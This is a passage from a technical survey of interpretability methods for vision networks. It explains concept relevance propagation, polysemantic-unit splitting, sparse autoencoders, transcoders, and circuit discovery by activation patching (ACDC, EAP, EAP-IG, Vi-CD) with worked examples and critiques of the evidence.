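where $\theta$ is the set of conditions the user has chosen, and $m_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In layers without a condition, every $m_j$ is 1.

Suppose the logit for "dog" is 10, and in one layer a fur channel has relevance 6, an eye channel 3 and all the others together 1. LRP passes all 10 down to the pixels and produces one map. With the condition "fur", CRP sets the relevance of the other channels to zero and passes down only the 6. This map shows where the fur evidence is, and its scores add up to 6, apart from what the network's constants absorb.

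Because the formula is linear in $R_j$, the maps for all the channels of one layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. The ordinary map therefore loses information. It merges concepts that occupy the same place, and a pixel that scores +0.4 through one channel and −0.4 through another gets a score of zero.

Achtibat and colleagues found such a conflict in a VGG-16 network, among a group of channels that all responded to buttons. For a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. A method that ranked these channels by activation would have treated them as near duplicates.

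CRP can also trace relevance from one channel to the channels below it. Summing the relevance passed between two channels over all positions scores their connection, and the scored connections form a small circuit for one photograph. In a picture of a bee-eater, CRP traced the relevance of a channel for animals on branches to channels for horizontal wood, colourful feathers and similar patterns.

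Achtibat and colleagues interpret a channel by collecting the images on which it is most relevant to a class, instead of those that activate it most. For one group of channels in VGG-16, the most activating images suggested white strokes in general, while the most relevant images showed that the network used these channels to detect written characters. The characters were watermarks on photographs of safes. When the team switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark helped but was not decisive.

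One of these channels, 361, also reacted to watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. It detected whiskers in photographs of pumas and the web itself in photographs of spider webs. Pruning the channel to remove the watermark shortcut could therefore harm the recognition of pumas. Comparing classes with CRP reveals these different uses, but CRP does not split the channel. If a photograph contained both whiskers and a watermark, the map for channel 361 would mark both. The formula assumes, for simplicity, that each channel stands for one concept.

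A user study used two networks, one of which relied on a black border around the image. Groups of 25 people had to judge from explanations whether a network relied on the border.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The participants with integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident, and those with CRP rated their explanations least clear. The participants already knew which flaw to look for. The CRP group also saw example images as well as heat maps, so the study does not show how much the conditional maps contributed on their own.

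### Splitting a polysemantic unit

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) try to separate the meanings that CRP leaves together in one unit. They suppose that a unit becomes polysemantic because several circuits run through it. If so, photographs of dogs and of mazes may activate the same unit through different units in the layer below.

For unit $k$ in layer $L$, the procedure is:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the unit most.
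2. For each image, score every unit $i$ in the layer below by $R_i=A_i\,\partial A_k/\partial A_i$, its activation times the gradient of the upper unit. This gives one list of scores per image.
3. Divide the lists into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each list to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
4. Treat each centre as a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, compute its list of scores and assign it to the nearest centre.

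Suppose the layer below has units for fur, snouts and straight lines. Two dog photographs give the scores (5, 3, 0) and (4, 4, 1), and two mazes give (0, 0, 7) and (1, 0, 6). The dog centre is (4.5, 3.5, 0.5) and the maze centre is (0.5, 0, 6.5). A new photograph with scores (3, 2, 1) is 2.2 from the dog centre and 6.4 from the maze centre, so the procedure assigns it to the dog neuron.

The scores are almost the same as those Rajaram and colleagues use in CLA, but PURE groups the images before averaging, whereas CLA averages over all of them.

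Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. They cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit, turned the crops into vectors with CLIP, and compared the average distance within groups to the average distance between groups, since good groups are compact and far apart. PURE separated the images better than an earlier method that groups them by their activations, in all three networks and for two to five groups per unit. On ResNet-101 it did nearly as well as grouping the crops directly with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

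The activation-based method does worse because activations reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the method scored its images as dissimilar when some also contained boats and others aeroplanes. These objects do not affect PURE's result if they do not contribute to the unit's response.

Few units may need this treatment. Grouping the crops by their CLIP vectors alone showed a clear division in a few hundred of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50. K-means returns two groups even for a unit with one meaning, and two groups cannot separate three meanings. The evaluation also depends on how CLIP measures similarity. One unit seemed to detect triangular shapes in both dog ears and toy windmills, but CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups.

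PURE explains how a unit receives its input, but it doesn't change the unit's output. The dog neuron and the maze neuron share one activation and one set of outgoing weights, so the unit's output doesn't indicate which of them was active. Dreyer and colleagues compare pictures and don't intervene in the network, whereas Hamblin and colleagues ran the circuits they had pruned from polysemantic channels.

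### Directions as concepts

A concept may also be spread over many channels, none of which represents it alone. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) treats concepts as points or directions in a layer's activation space and then measures how concepts in different layers are connected.

The algorithm starts with photographs of one class, such as tow trucks. In the highest selected layer, it divides each photograph into regions with similar activations. It then subdivides each region using the activations of the next layer down, and so on. For every layer, it blacks out everything outside a region, runs the result through the network and averages the activations over all positions. K-means groups these averages, and each cluster's centre is treated as a concept, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance.

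A link between concept $p$ in layer $j$ and concept $q$ in a later layer $l$ requires a direction for the earlier concept. Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to distinguish regions that show $p$ from random images, and take the direction $V_p$ perpendicular to its boundary. For a region $x$ that shows the later concept, they ask whether a small step along $V_p$ would bring the later activations closer to the centre $c_q$:

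$$S_{p,q}(x)=-\,\nabla\big\lVert f_l(f_j(x))-c_q\big\rVert_2\cdot V_p .$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the activation in layer $j$, $f_l$ computes the later layer from it, and the gradient is with respect to $f_j(x)$. The published formula has no minus sign, but the explanation that accompanies it requires one. The strength of the link is the share of regions with a positive score:

$$e_{p,q}=\frac{\big|\{x\in M_q:S_{p,q}(x)>0\}\big|}{|M_q|},$$

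where $M_q$ is the set of regions that show $q$. If a step towards "wheel" brings 45 of 50 regions closer to "wheel on the road", the link has a strength of 0.9.

The strength measures how consistent an influence is, not how large. A step that moves all 50 regions closer, even very slightly, gives a strength of 1. A direction chosen at random averages 0.5, not 0, because its opposite is just as likely. Kowal and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with different random images and discard links that fail a significance test.

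They validated each stage separately. The regions covered 4% of the image in an early layer of ResNet-50 and 48% in a late one, growing with the area of the image that a unit in the layer can respond to. An older method, which segments the image by colour, produced regions of about 2% of the image in every layer. To test the concepts, they subtracted them from the activations during a normal run. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, but this is a weak comparison because a random direction may have little to do with any activation the network produces.

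The team tested the links using correlation. For each concept, they averaged the link strengths along all paths to the class and compared the result with the sum of the class logits over the concept's regions. The two values were positively correlated in VGG-16 and in a vision transformer. But the sum depends on both how many regions a concept has and how strongly each one supports the class, and the team didn't cut any links to see whether the later concept weakened.

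The connectomes are still useful for forming hypotheses. When ResNet-50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, most regions of the image lay closer to the rickshaw concepts, including the collapsible hood from the second layer onward. Kowal and colleagues say only that this may have caused the error.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from a large number of activations instead of from images of one class. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features out of a long list:

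$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one thing.

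*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trains such autoencoders on the residual stream in every layer of three vision transformers. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the autoencoders' features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The researchers then labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Features for colours and lines dominated the early layers, while features for objects and their parts dominated the later ones.

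The circuit search works back from the class logit. For a feature with activation $u$ and a feature $d$ in the next layer, the connection has the score

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $m$ is the logit of the class minus the average logit, and $u'$ is the median activation of the first feature over the dataset. The score estimates how much of the logit would disappear through this connection if $u$ fell to its usual value. The search selects the $k$ most important features in the last layer, then the $k$ features before it with the strongest connections to those already selected, and continues to the first layer.

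The paper ran the same search with neurons instead of features. The table shows the share of the class logit that a circuit preserves when run alone, the same measure the paper used in its comparison with CLA.

| Network | Random neurons | Neuron circuit | Random features | Feature circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 24.9% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 24.7% | 42.8% | 27.5% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 25.0% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 82.3% |

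The difference is largest in CLIP, where the neuron circuits did little better than random ones. This is good evidence that the classes depend on directions that no small set of neurons captures. But the measure covers only one logit, so it does not show that a circuit reproduces the network's other outputs or its errors.

The circuits that people can read are also much smaller than many of those in the test. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the paper's diagram shows three features per layer. Green colour comes first, round shapes appear in layer 6, and a feature specific to this apple appears in layer 9. The percentages in the table are averages over many circuit sizes and do not apply to this diagram.

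### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates a whole MLP block instead of a single activation vector. It receives the block's input and learns to produce its output from a small number of features. Let $e_t$ be the direction in which feature $t$ reads its input and $d_s$ the direction that an earlier feature $s$ writes. If nothing but the residual stream lies between them, and one ignores the rescaling, $s$ adds

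$$z_s\,(e_t\cdot d_s)$$

to the input of $t$. The factor in brackets is the same for every image, so it plays the part of the weights that Olah and colleagues read by hand. Attention complicates this picture because it depends on the image. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, holds attention fixed at its values for each prompt, and its circuits therefore apply to one prompt at a time.

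In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) use transcoders to study how CLIP and DINO, another family of vision transformers, recognise abstract ideas. They suspect that the networks recognise "angry", for example, through concrete things such as fire. Their dataset has 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words, and a language model listed what is visible in each icon.

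The method scores each connection by activation times gradient, keeps only the positive scores, and passes credit back from the logit in proportion to them. For example, if a feature has incoming scores of 3, 1 and −2, the first source gets three quarters of its credit, the second a quarter and the third nothing. This resembles LRP without negative evidence. In the resulting circuits, colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects came before the abstract concept. Icons that contained the written word used a different route. Interventions on the intermediate features supported their role.

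The labels in these circuits call for some caution. Features can still be polysemantic, so Ding and colleagues allow only labels for things present in the icon. A feature for "red" and "circle" is labeled "red" if the icon has no circle. This rule makes every label plausible for its image, even if the feature represents something else. The transcoders were also trained on ImageNet photographs, which look very different from icons, and they keep 1,024 features active at once.

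### When the reconstruction is imperfect

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both leave an error, the difference between the real activation and the reconstruction. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the autoencoders could miss up to 15% of the variance in a layer. Variance does not measure importance, so the missing part may contain little or much of the evidence for the class.

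Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured what happens when transcoders take over from the MLP blocks. They used cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct each block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}z_i\,W^{\,i\to j}_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

For a CLIP model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, one version captured about 90% of the variance on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows the accuracy after replacement.

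| MLP blocks replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.42% |
| Last two | 80.58% |
| Last five | 80.44% |
| Last nine | 75.36% |
| All twelve | 68.90% |
| All twelve, for the class token only | 80.86% |

Errors build up because each transcoder learned from the original network's activations but now receives input that earlier transcoders have distorted. Ordinary transcoders, which use one layer each, did about as well, reaching 70.10% accuracy when they replaced all twelve blocks. In a model with smaller patches, the same type of cross-layer transcoder lowered accuracy only from 84.34% to 80.94%.

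Replacing the blocks for the class token alone doesn't lower accuracy, but the patches still pass through the original MLPs, which process most of the information about the picture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one replacement even raised accuracy from 61.65% to 63.18%. Chatzoudis and colleagues treat such gains as a strength of the method, but like the gains from pruning AlexNet, they mean that the modified network behaves differently from the original.

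They also used the sum over layers to score how much each layer contributes to the last MLP block's output. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring layer's term lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four terms gave 80.56%. On photographs from another dataset, COCO, removing the top term lowered accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points. The scores apply to whole layers rather than single features, and they did not compare the selected layers with random ones.

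One way to avoid a build-up of errors is to add the missing part back. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, adds the error to the circuit as a separate node. Suppose the features contribute 8 to a logit of 10 and the error contributes 2. The graph with the error node accounts for the full 10, but a fifth of it has no known interpretation. Removing the node leaves only parts that can be interpreted, but the graph then describes a model whose logit is 8. Error nodes sometimes appear in the middle of an explanation. For example, in the residual replacement model, the circuit for a feature that detects the left side of an object includes the error of layer 2.

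### Concepts and the original network

Unlike channels and attention heads, which are part of the network itself, features depend on a second training run and on choices such as how many features to learn and how many may be active. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that there is no consensus on these settings for vision transformers and tests a range of them. The evidence is also still narrow. For example, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis covers one model and fairly small samples.

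Researchers can nevertheless test a feature in the original network by subtracting its direction from the residual stream and leaving everything else in place, including the reconstruction error. If the output changes as predicted, the direction matters in the network, regardless of how it was found.

ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti. In the residual replacement model's circuit for one such photograph, for example, a graffiti feature fed into the freight car feature. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature and similarly misleading features for six other classes, then measured how well the network distinguished images of the real object from images that contained only the misleading feature. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (from 84.9% to 84.8%). A method that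 analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917.

This result supports the claim that the network uses a graffiti direction as evidence for freight cars. It does not show which attention heads or MLP neurons compute the direction, because the method estimates connections with gradients that pass straight through both. Identifying them requires a circuit made of the heads and neurons themselves.

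## Circuits of connections in vision transformers

Every attention head and MLP block in a vision transformer adds its output to a shared sum, the residual stream. Researchers can therefore change what one component passes to another without changing the rest of the network, and a circuit can consist of individual connections between heads and MLP blocks. The methods for finding such circuits come from research on language models, and Żukowska and colleagues adapted one to images.

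### The residual stream

At each position in the sequence, the input to a component $v$ is the sum of everything that earlier components have added to the stream:

$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u\to v} r_u ,$$

where $r_u$ is the output of component $u$ and the original vector for the patch or class token counts as a component of its own.

In a convolutional network without skip connections, a channel's output goes only to the next layer, so methods such as CLA score connections between neighbouring layers. In a 12-layer transformer, the output of a head in layer 2 stays in the residual stream and is part of the input to every component in layers 3 to 12. Many researchers therefore follow *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and draw a connection from each component to every later one. A head can affect the logits directly, by adding to the final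 sum, and indirectly, through later components that use its output.

Because the input is a sum, one term can change while the others stay the same. Suppose one entry of the stream contains 2 from the patch vector, 3 from a head that responds to wheels and 1 from all other components, for a total of 6. On a picture without a car, the wheel head would add only 0.5. To alter the wheel head's connection to the MLP block in layer 6, a program gives that block an input of 3.5 instead of 6. Every other component still receives the full 3 from the wheel head. However, each component rescales its input before using it, so changing one term also slightly changes how much the others count.

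### Activation patching

The value of 0.5 in this example comes from a second input, and using such a value is what distinguishes activation patching from setting a contribution to zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, illustrate the pairing of inputs with the sentence openings "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". A language model continues the clean version with "are" and the corrupted version with "is". The procedure for one connection is:

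1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the clean input, but replace the contribution that passes through the chosen connection with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved, for example by the difference between the scores for "are" and "is".

If the preference for "are" drops, the connection carried information about whether the subject was plural. A connection that carries information only about the cabinet has nearly the same value in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. Patching therefore detects only what differs between the two inputs.

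Setting a contribution to zero can push the model into a state it never reaches on real inputs, so the output may collapse even if the component is unimportant. Black pixels cause the same problem in deletion tests for heat maps. Replacing the contribution with one from a corrupted run at least uses a value the component produces on an actual input, although the combination of clean and corrupted values may still be unusual.

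The same operation can test a whole circuit. Let $i_{uv}$ be 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde r_u$ be the saved output from the corrupted run. Each component then receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u\to v}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u+(1-i_{uv})\,\tilde r_u\big).$$

The run is the normal clean run if the circuit contains every connection, and the corrupted run if it contains none. Hanna and colleagues point out that $r_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, which may differ from the clean output of $u$ because some of the inputs to $u$ may be corrupted.

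### Pruning one connection at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, repeats activation patching until few connections remain. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the full set of connections $G$ as the current circuit $H$ and visits the components from the output back to the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming connections and patches each one in turn. It removes connection $e$ permanently if

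$$D(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D(G\,\|\,H)<\tau ,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the circuit, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the user chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

The condition compares each candidate with the current circuit rather than with the full model, so small losses can add up. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and the program removes 1,000 connections, the final divergence could be as high as 10.

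Updating the circuit after every removal does help with units that back each other up, such as the two wheel units from the earlier example, which contribute 0.8 each to a car unit with output $\min(1,a+b)$. Removing either one alone lowers the output by only 0.2, so scoring them separately with a threshold of 0.3 would discard both. A sequential search removes one but keeps the other, because removing both would lower the output by a further 0.8. Which one remains depends on the order of the search, and in one of their experiments Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result.

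ACDC was tested on language tasks for which researchers had already traced a circuit by hand. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which were in the circuit found by hand, and it recovered all five types of component in that circuit.

Other settings gave much worse results. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when the team patched with corrupted activations but recovered both circuits perfectly when they patched with zeros. It also tended to miss heads that work against the correct answer. In the task of choosing the right name, it found none of these heads when it pruned by the difference between two logits, and found them only at very small thresholds when it used the divergence. Conmy and colleagues call the method very sensitive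 to the choice of metric and corrupted inputs.

### Estimating every connection at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with a gradient. For the connection from $u$ to $v$, it estimates the change in the output measure $L$ as

$$\Delta L\approx(\tilde r_u-r_u)^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}.$$

The first factor is the change in the output of $u$, and the second is the sensitivity of $L$ to the input of $v$. If the corrupted input lowers the wheel head's contribution by 2, and the gradients at the inputs of two later MLP blocks are 0.3 and −0.1, the two connections score −0.6 and 0.2. One forward pass on each input and one backward pass are enough to score all connections, and the user keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

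Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP matched circuits traced by hand better than ACDC did on two of three language tasks. But its scores were poor estimates of the effects of actual patching. On one small model, they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were on average about twice as large. Circuits traced by hand are also an uncertain standard, since people may have missed connections or included unnecessary ones. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most connections, then ACDC on the rest.

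EAP also has the saturation problem of the plain gradient, so a connection can score zero even if patching it would change the output a great deal. If the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unpatched model, every connection scores zero, because the gradient is taken at the unpatched model, where the divergence is at its minimum.

EAP-IG, the version by Hanna and colleagues, borrows the solution from integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over $m$ inputs on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean one:

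$$\Delta L\approx(\tilde r_u-r_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(\tilde z+\tfrac km(z-\tilde z)\big)}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v},$$

where $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the vectors that represent the clean and corrupted inputs when they enter the model. In a language model these blends correspond to no real sentence. In a vision transformer, a linear map turns patches into vectors, so blending the vectors is equivalent to cross-fading two photographs. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes the method roughly five times as expensive as EAP but still far cheaper than a run per connection.

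On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits matched the full model's performance as well as or better than EAP circuits of the same size. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement, where EAP circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. EAP had given a low score to the essential connection from the input to the first MLP block, and it had selected many heads without any incoming connection. On the task of choosing the right name, however, circuits based on real patching clearly outperformed both when all three methods used a logit difference. EAP-IG worked better on that task with the divergence than with the logit difference, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers also commonly use the divergence to judge the finished circuit, so the criteria for selecting and testing it are then closely aligned.

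*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the activation difference used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A component's coefficient is its relevance divided by its activation. The backward pass that calculates it treats several quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the divisor in the rescaling step, and the ratio of output to input in the MLP's nonlinear functions. Relevance patching takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

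The table compares the estimates for the earlier saturation example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where the clean value of $x$ is 2. The relevance estimate holds the ratio of output to input constant at $\tfrac12$.

| Corrupted value | True change | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A fixed ratio is exact when the corrupted value is zero, but here it overestimates the effect of a smaller change. On 100 pairs of sentences, relevance patching's scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large still had a correlation of 0.956 with real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching with plain gradients. Its advantage was smaller for the outputs of attention blocks, and a user has to choose suitable LRP rules for each architecture. These tests scored whole components rather than connections, and only in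 language models.

### From sentences to photographs

Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), a method from Żukowska and colleagues, uses the pruning loop of ACDC but changes the graph, the corrupted inputs and the pruning criterion.

The full graph has too many connections to test one by one with a reasonable amount of compute. Most of them lead into attention heads, since each head can receive its own version of every earlier output. In the most detailed graphs, each head has separate inputs for the query, the key and the value. The query and key determine how strongly positions draw on one another, and the value determines what information moves. Vi-CD gives each attention block a single input node that all its heads share, while the heads keep separate outputs. The table shows the resulting number of connections in a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as ViT-B.

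| Connections into | Three inputs per head | One input per head | One input per block (Vi-CD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31,320 | 10,440 | 870 |
| MLP blocks | 1,014 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Logits | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 | 11,611 | 2,041 |

The first total matches the figure that Hanna and colleagues give for GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers and heads. Merging the inputs does not change what the network computes, but it makes the circuits less specific. A Vi-CD circuit can show that a head in layer 2 sends information to the attention block in layer 5, but not which of that block's 12 heads uses it. If one of those heads depends on the connection and another would work better without it, the circuit must include it for both.

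Corrupting a photograph is harder than corrupting a sentence. Changing "keys" to "key" replaces only one word, but a zebra covers many patches, and no single patch represents "zebra". Vi-CD uses pictures from ForAug, a dataset made by cutting the main object out of ImageNet photographs and filling the gap by inpainting. Patches outside the gap stay the same, so the original and inpainted images differ mainly in the object.

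For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly. It removes a connection if patching it with its value from the inpainted image barely lowers the logit of the target class, such as "zebra". Żukowska and colleagues prefer this criterion to the divergence over all classes because it is tied directly to the target class. Since it measures only one logit, it may miss connections that work against the class, as ACDC did with a logit difference. It also ignores competing classes, so a circuit could preserve the zebra logit while the logit for "horse" overtakes it. The team therefore evaluates the finished circuit by accuracy instead.

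The team chose a threshold for each class that kept more than 80% of the performance with as few connections as possible. On ViT-B, the thresholds ranged from about 0.016 for the miniature poodle to 0.072 for the garbage truck. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on this tuning, which complicates comparisons between classes.

### How small the circuits are

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained with ImageNet labels and on an OpenCLIP model of similar design. They restricted each model to its circuit, giving all other connections their values from the inpainted image, and measured accuracy on the target class. This measure of faithfulness is one-sided because it does not count images of other classes that the circuit wrongly assigns to the target.

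On ViT-B, Vi-CD circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections (at most 204 of 2,041) had near-perfect accuracy. EAP-IG was the best of the faster methods, but it needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference to EAP-IG's results. Plain EAP's accuracy was close to that of random pruning at every circuit size. Results were similar on OpenCLIP, where the faster methods had low accuracy until their circuits included a much larger share of the network.

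All methods used the same simplified graph, so the merged input nodes do not explain the difference. Vi-CD measures the real effect of each connection and updates the circuit after every removal, whereas EAP and EAP-IG score all connections on the intact model. Ranking connections by their real patching effects, without updates, would separate these two factors. Hanna and colleagues found that such rankings did not always beat EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. Noisy gradients are another possible cause, since correcting them greatly improved the feature circuits of the residual replacement model. If they are the cause, relevance patching might do better, but Żukowska and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

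The range of classes is also unclear. The main text describes circuits for each ImageNet class, but the appendix lists thresholds for only 20 and describes the extraction for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes chosen because they are easy to tell apart. The method might need more connections for classes that are harder for the model to classify.

### Circuits for related classes

In OpenCLIP, circuits for similar classes shared more connections. The Pembroke corgi circuit overlapped much more with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver or tench circuits. The revolver circuit was closest to the circuits for rifles and assault rifles. Circuits for the same class varied between runs, but the pattern remained among the connections that appeared in every run, with the dog breeds forming a clear group.

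The overlap suggests that the model reuses the same connections for similar objects, though some of it may come from how OpenCLIP computes its logits. If the text encoder maps the names of two breeds to nearly the same vector, any change to the image's vector moves both logits by nearly the same amount, so pruning by either logit tends to keep the same connections.

Overlap also doesn't reliably show whether two circuits do the same job. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit GPT-2 small uses to name the country of a capital city with the one it uses to name the category of an object. The circuits shared 58% of their components. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% on categories. Running each corgi circuit on photographs of the other breed would test whether the two are interchangeable.

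Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits of two classes and found that the combined circuit could distinguish photographs of one class from those of the other without further training. They also ran Vi-CD on mixed sets of photographs from both classes. Most of the connections in the resulting circuits also appeared in circuits for each class alone. They conclude that distinguishing two classes relies on the same routes as recognising each of them. But for this comparison they pooled the class circuits from all repeated runs, which makes it easier for a connection to count as shared. Connections that the network needs for almost any object would also count as shared.

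### The cost of testing each connection

Vi-CD has to patch every connection at least once. With 2,041 connections and 128 photographs, finding a circuit for one class takes about 261,000 single-image forward passes. EAP needs 256 forward and 128 backward passes for the same photographs.

The computation required rises quickly with model size. ViT-Large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, has 10,225 connections even with merged attention inputs, about five times as many as ViT-B, and each pass through it takes more computation. Żukowska and colleagues leave the largest models to future work. Using EAP to discard most connections in advance, as Syed and colleagues recommend for language models, looks risky here because if its ranking is close to random, it will discard many connections the circuit needs. EAP-IG would be a safer filter, though it would have to keep a much larger share of the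 connections.

### What an unchanged background conceals

The choice of corrupted image also limits what Vi-CD can find. For example, a network may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. The road is in both the original and the inpainted photograph, so a head that responds only to it adds nearly the same vector in both runs ($\tilde r_u\approx r_u$). Patching its connections then changes almost nothing, and Vi-CD prunes them even if the network relies heavily on the road. EAP, EAP-IG and relevance patching have the same limitation with these image pairs, since each multiplies its score by $\tilde r_u-r_u$.

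Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. However, a circuit without road connections is no evidence that the network ignores roads. Testing whether the network uses roads as a shortcut would require image pairs that keep the car and change the background.

The background also affects how to read the accuracy of a circuit. When a Vi-CD circuit runs alone, the connections outside it still carry their values from the inpainted image, including everything they normally convey about the road. The circuit therefore supplies the evidence from the object while the rest of the network continues to supply the evidence from the background. If a model could recognise 30% of the inpainted car photographs from their surroundings, a circuit with no connections at all would score 30%. Hanna and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the score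 so that the corrupted run counts as 0 and the full model as 1:

$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'},$$

where $m$ is the performance of the circuit, $b$ that of the full model on clean inputs and $b'$ that of the model on corrupted inputs. In the example, a circuit with 90% accuracy in a model that recognises every original photograph would score $(90-30)/(100-30)$, or about 0.86. Żukowska and colleagues report the plain accuracy, with random circuits for comparison.

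The behaviour that the search isolates depends on the input pairs. In another experiment, Żukowska and colleagues used photographs with a misleading word written on them as the clean inputs and the same photographs without the word as the corrupted inputs. The resulting circuits carry the influence of the text instead of the object, and the team used them to make OpenCLIP less susceptible to misleading text.

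## How pixel scores and circuit paths are mathematically related

Gradient times input scores a pixel, and activation times gradient scores a unit inside the network. The formulas are similar because both add up contributions from the same paths through the network. This correspondence is exact in a ReLU network without biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums).

### One sum, grouped by pixel or by unit

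A path starts at a pixel, passes through one unit in each layer and ends at the logit. In a convolutional network, each position of a channel's map counts as a separate unit here, and the channel's score is the sum over its positions. On image $x$, the path $p$ from pixel $i$ through units $j_1,\dots,j_L$ contributes

$$c_p(x)=x_i\,w_{i j_1}w_{j_1j_2}\cdots w_{j_LS}$$

if every unit on it is active, and zero otherwise. The $w$'s are the weights along the path, and the last one leads to the logit $S$.

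These contributions add up to the logit. For any given image, each ReLU unit either outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or is off. One can therefore replace every activation in the formula for the logit with the weighted sum of the activations below it, and repeat until only pixels remain. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives the full expansion and notes that it also covers convolution and pooling, which are linear for a given image.

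A small enough change to the image switches no unit on or off, unless a unit sits exactly at its threshold. The gradient at pixel $i$ is then the sum, over all active paths from that pixel, of the product of the weights. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the gradient in this form. Multiplying it by $x_i$ gives

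$$x_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{p\text{ from }i}c_p(x).$$

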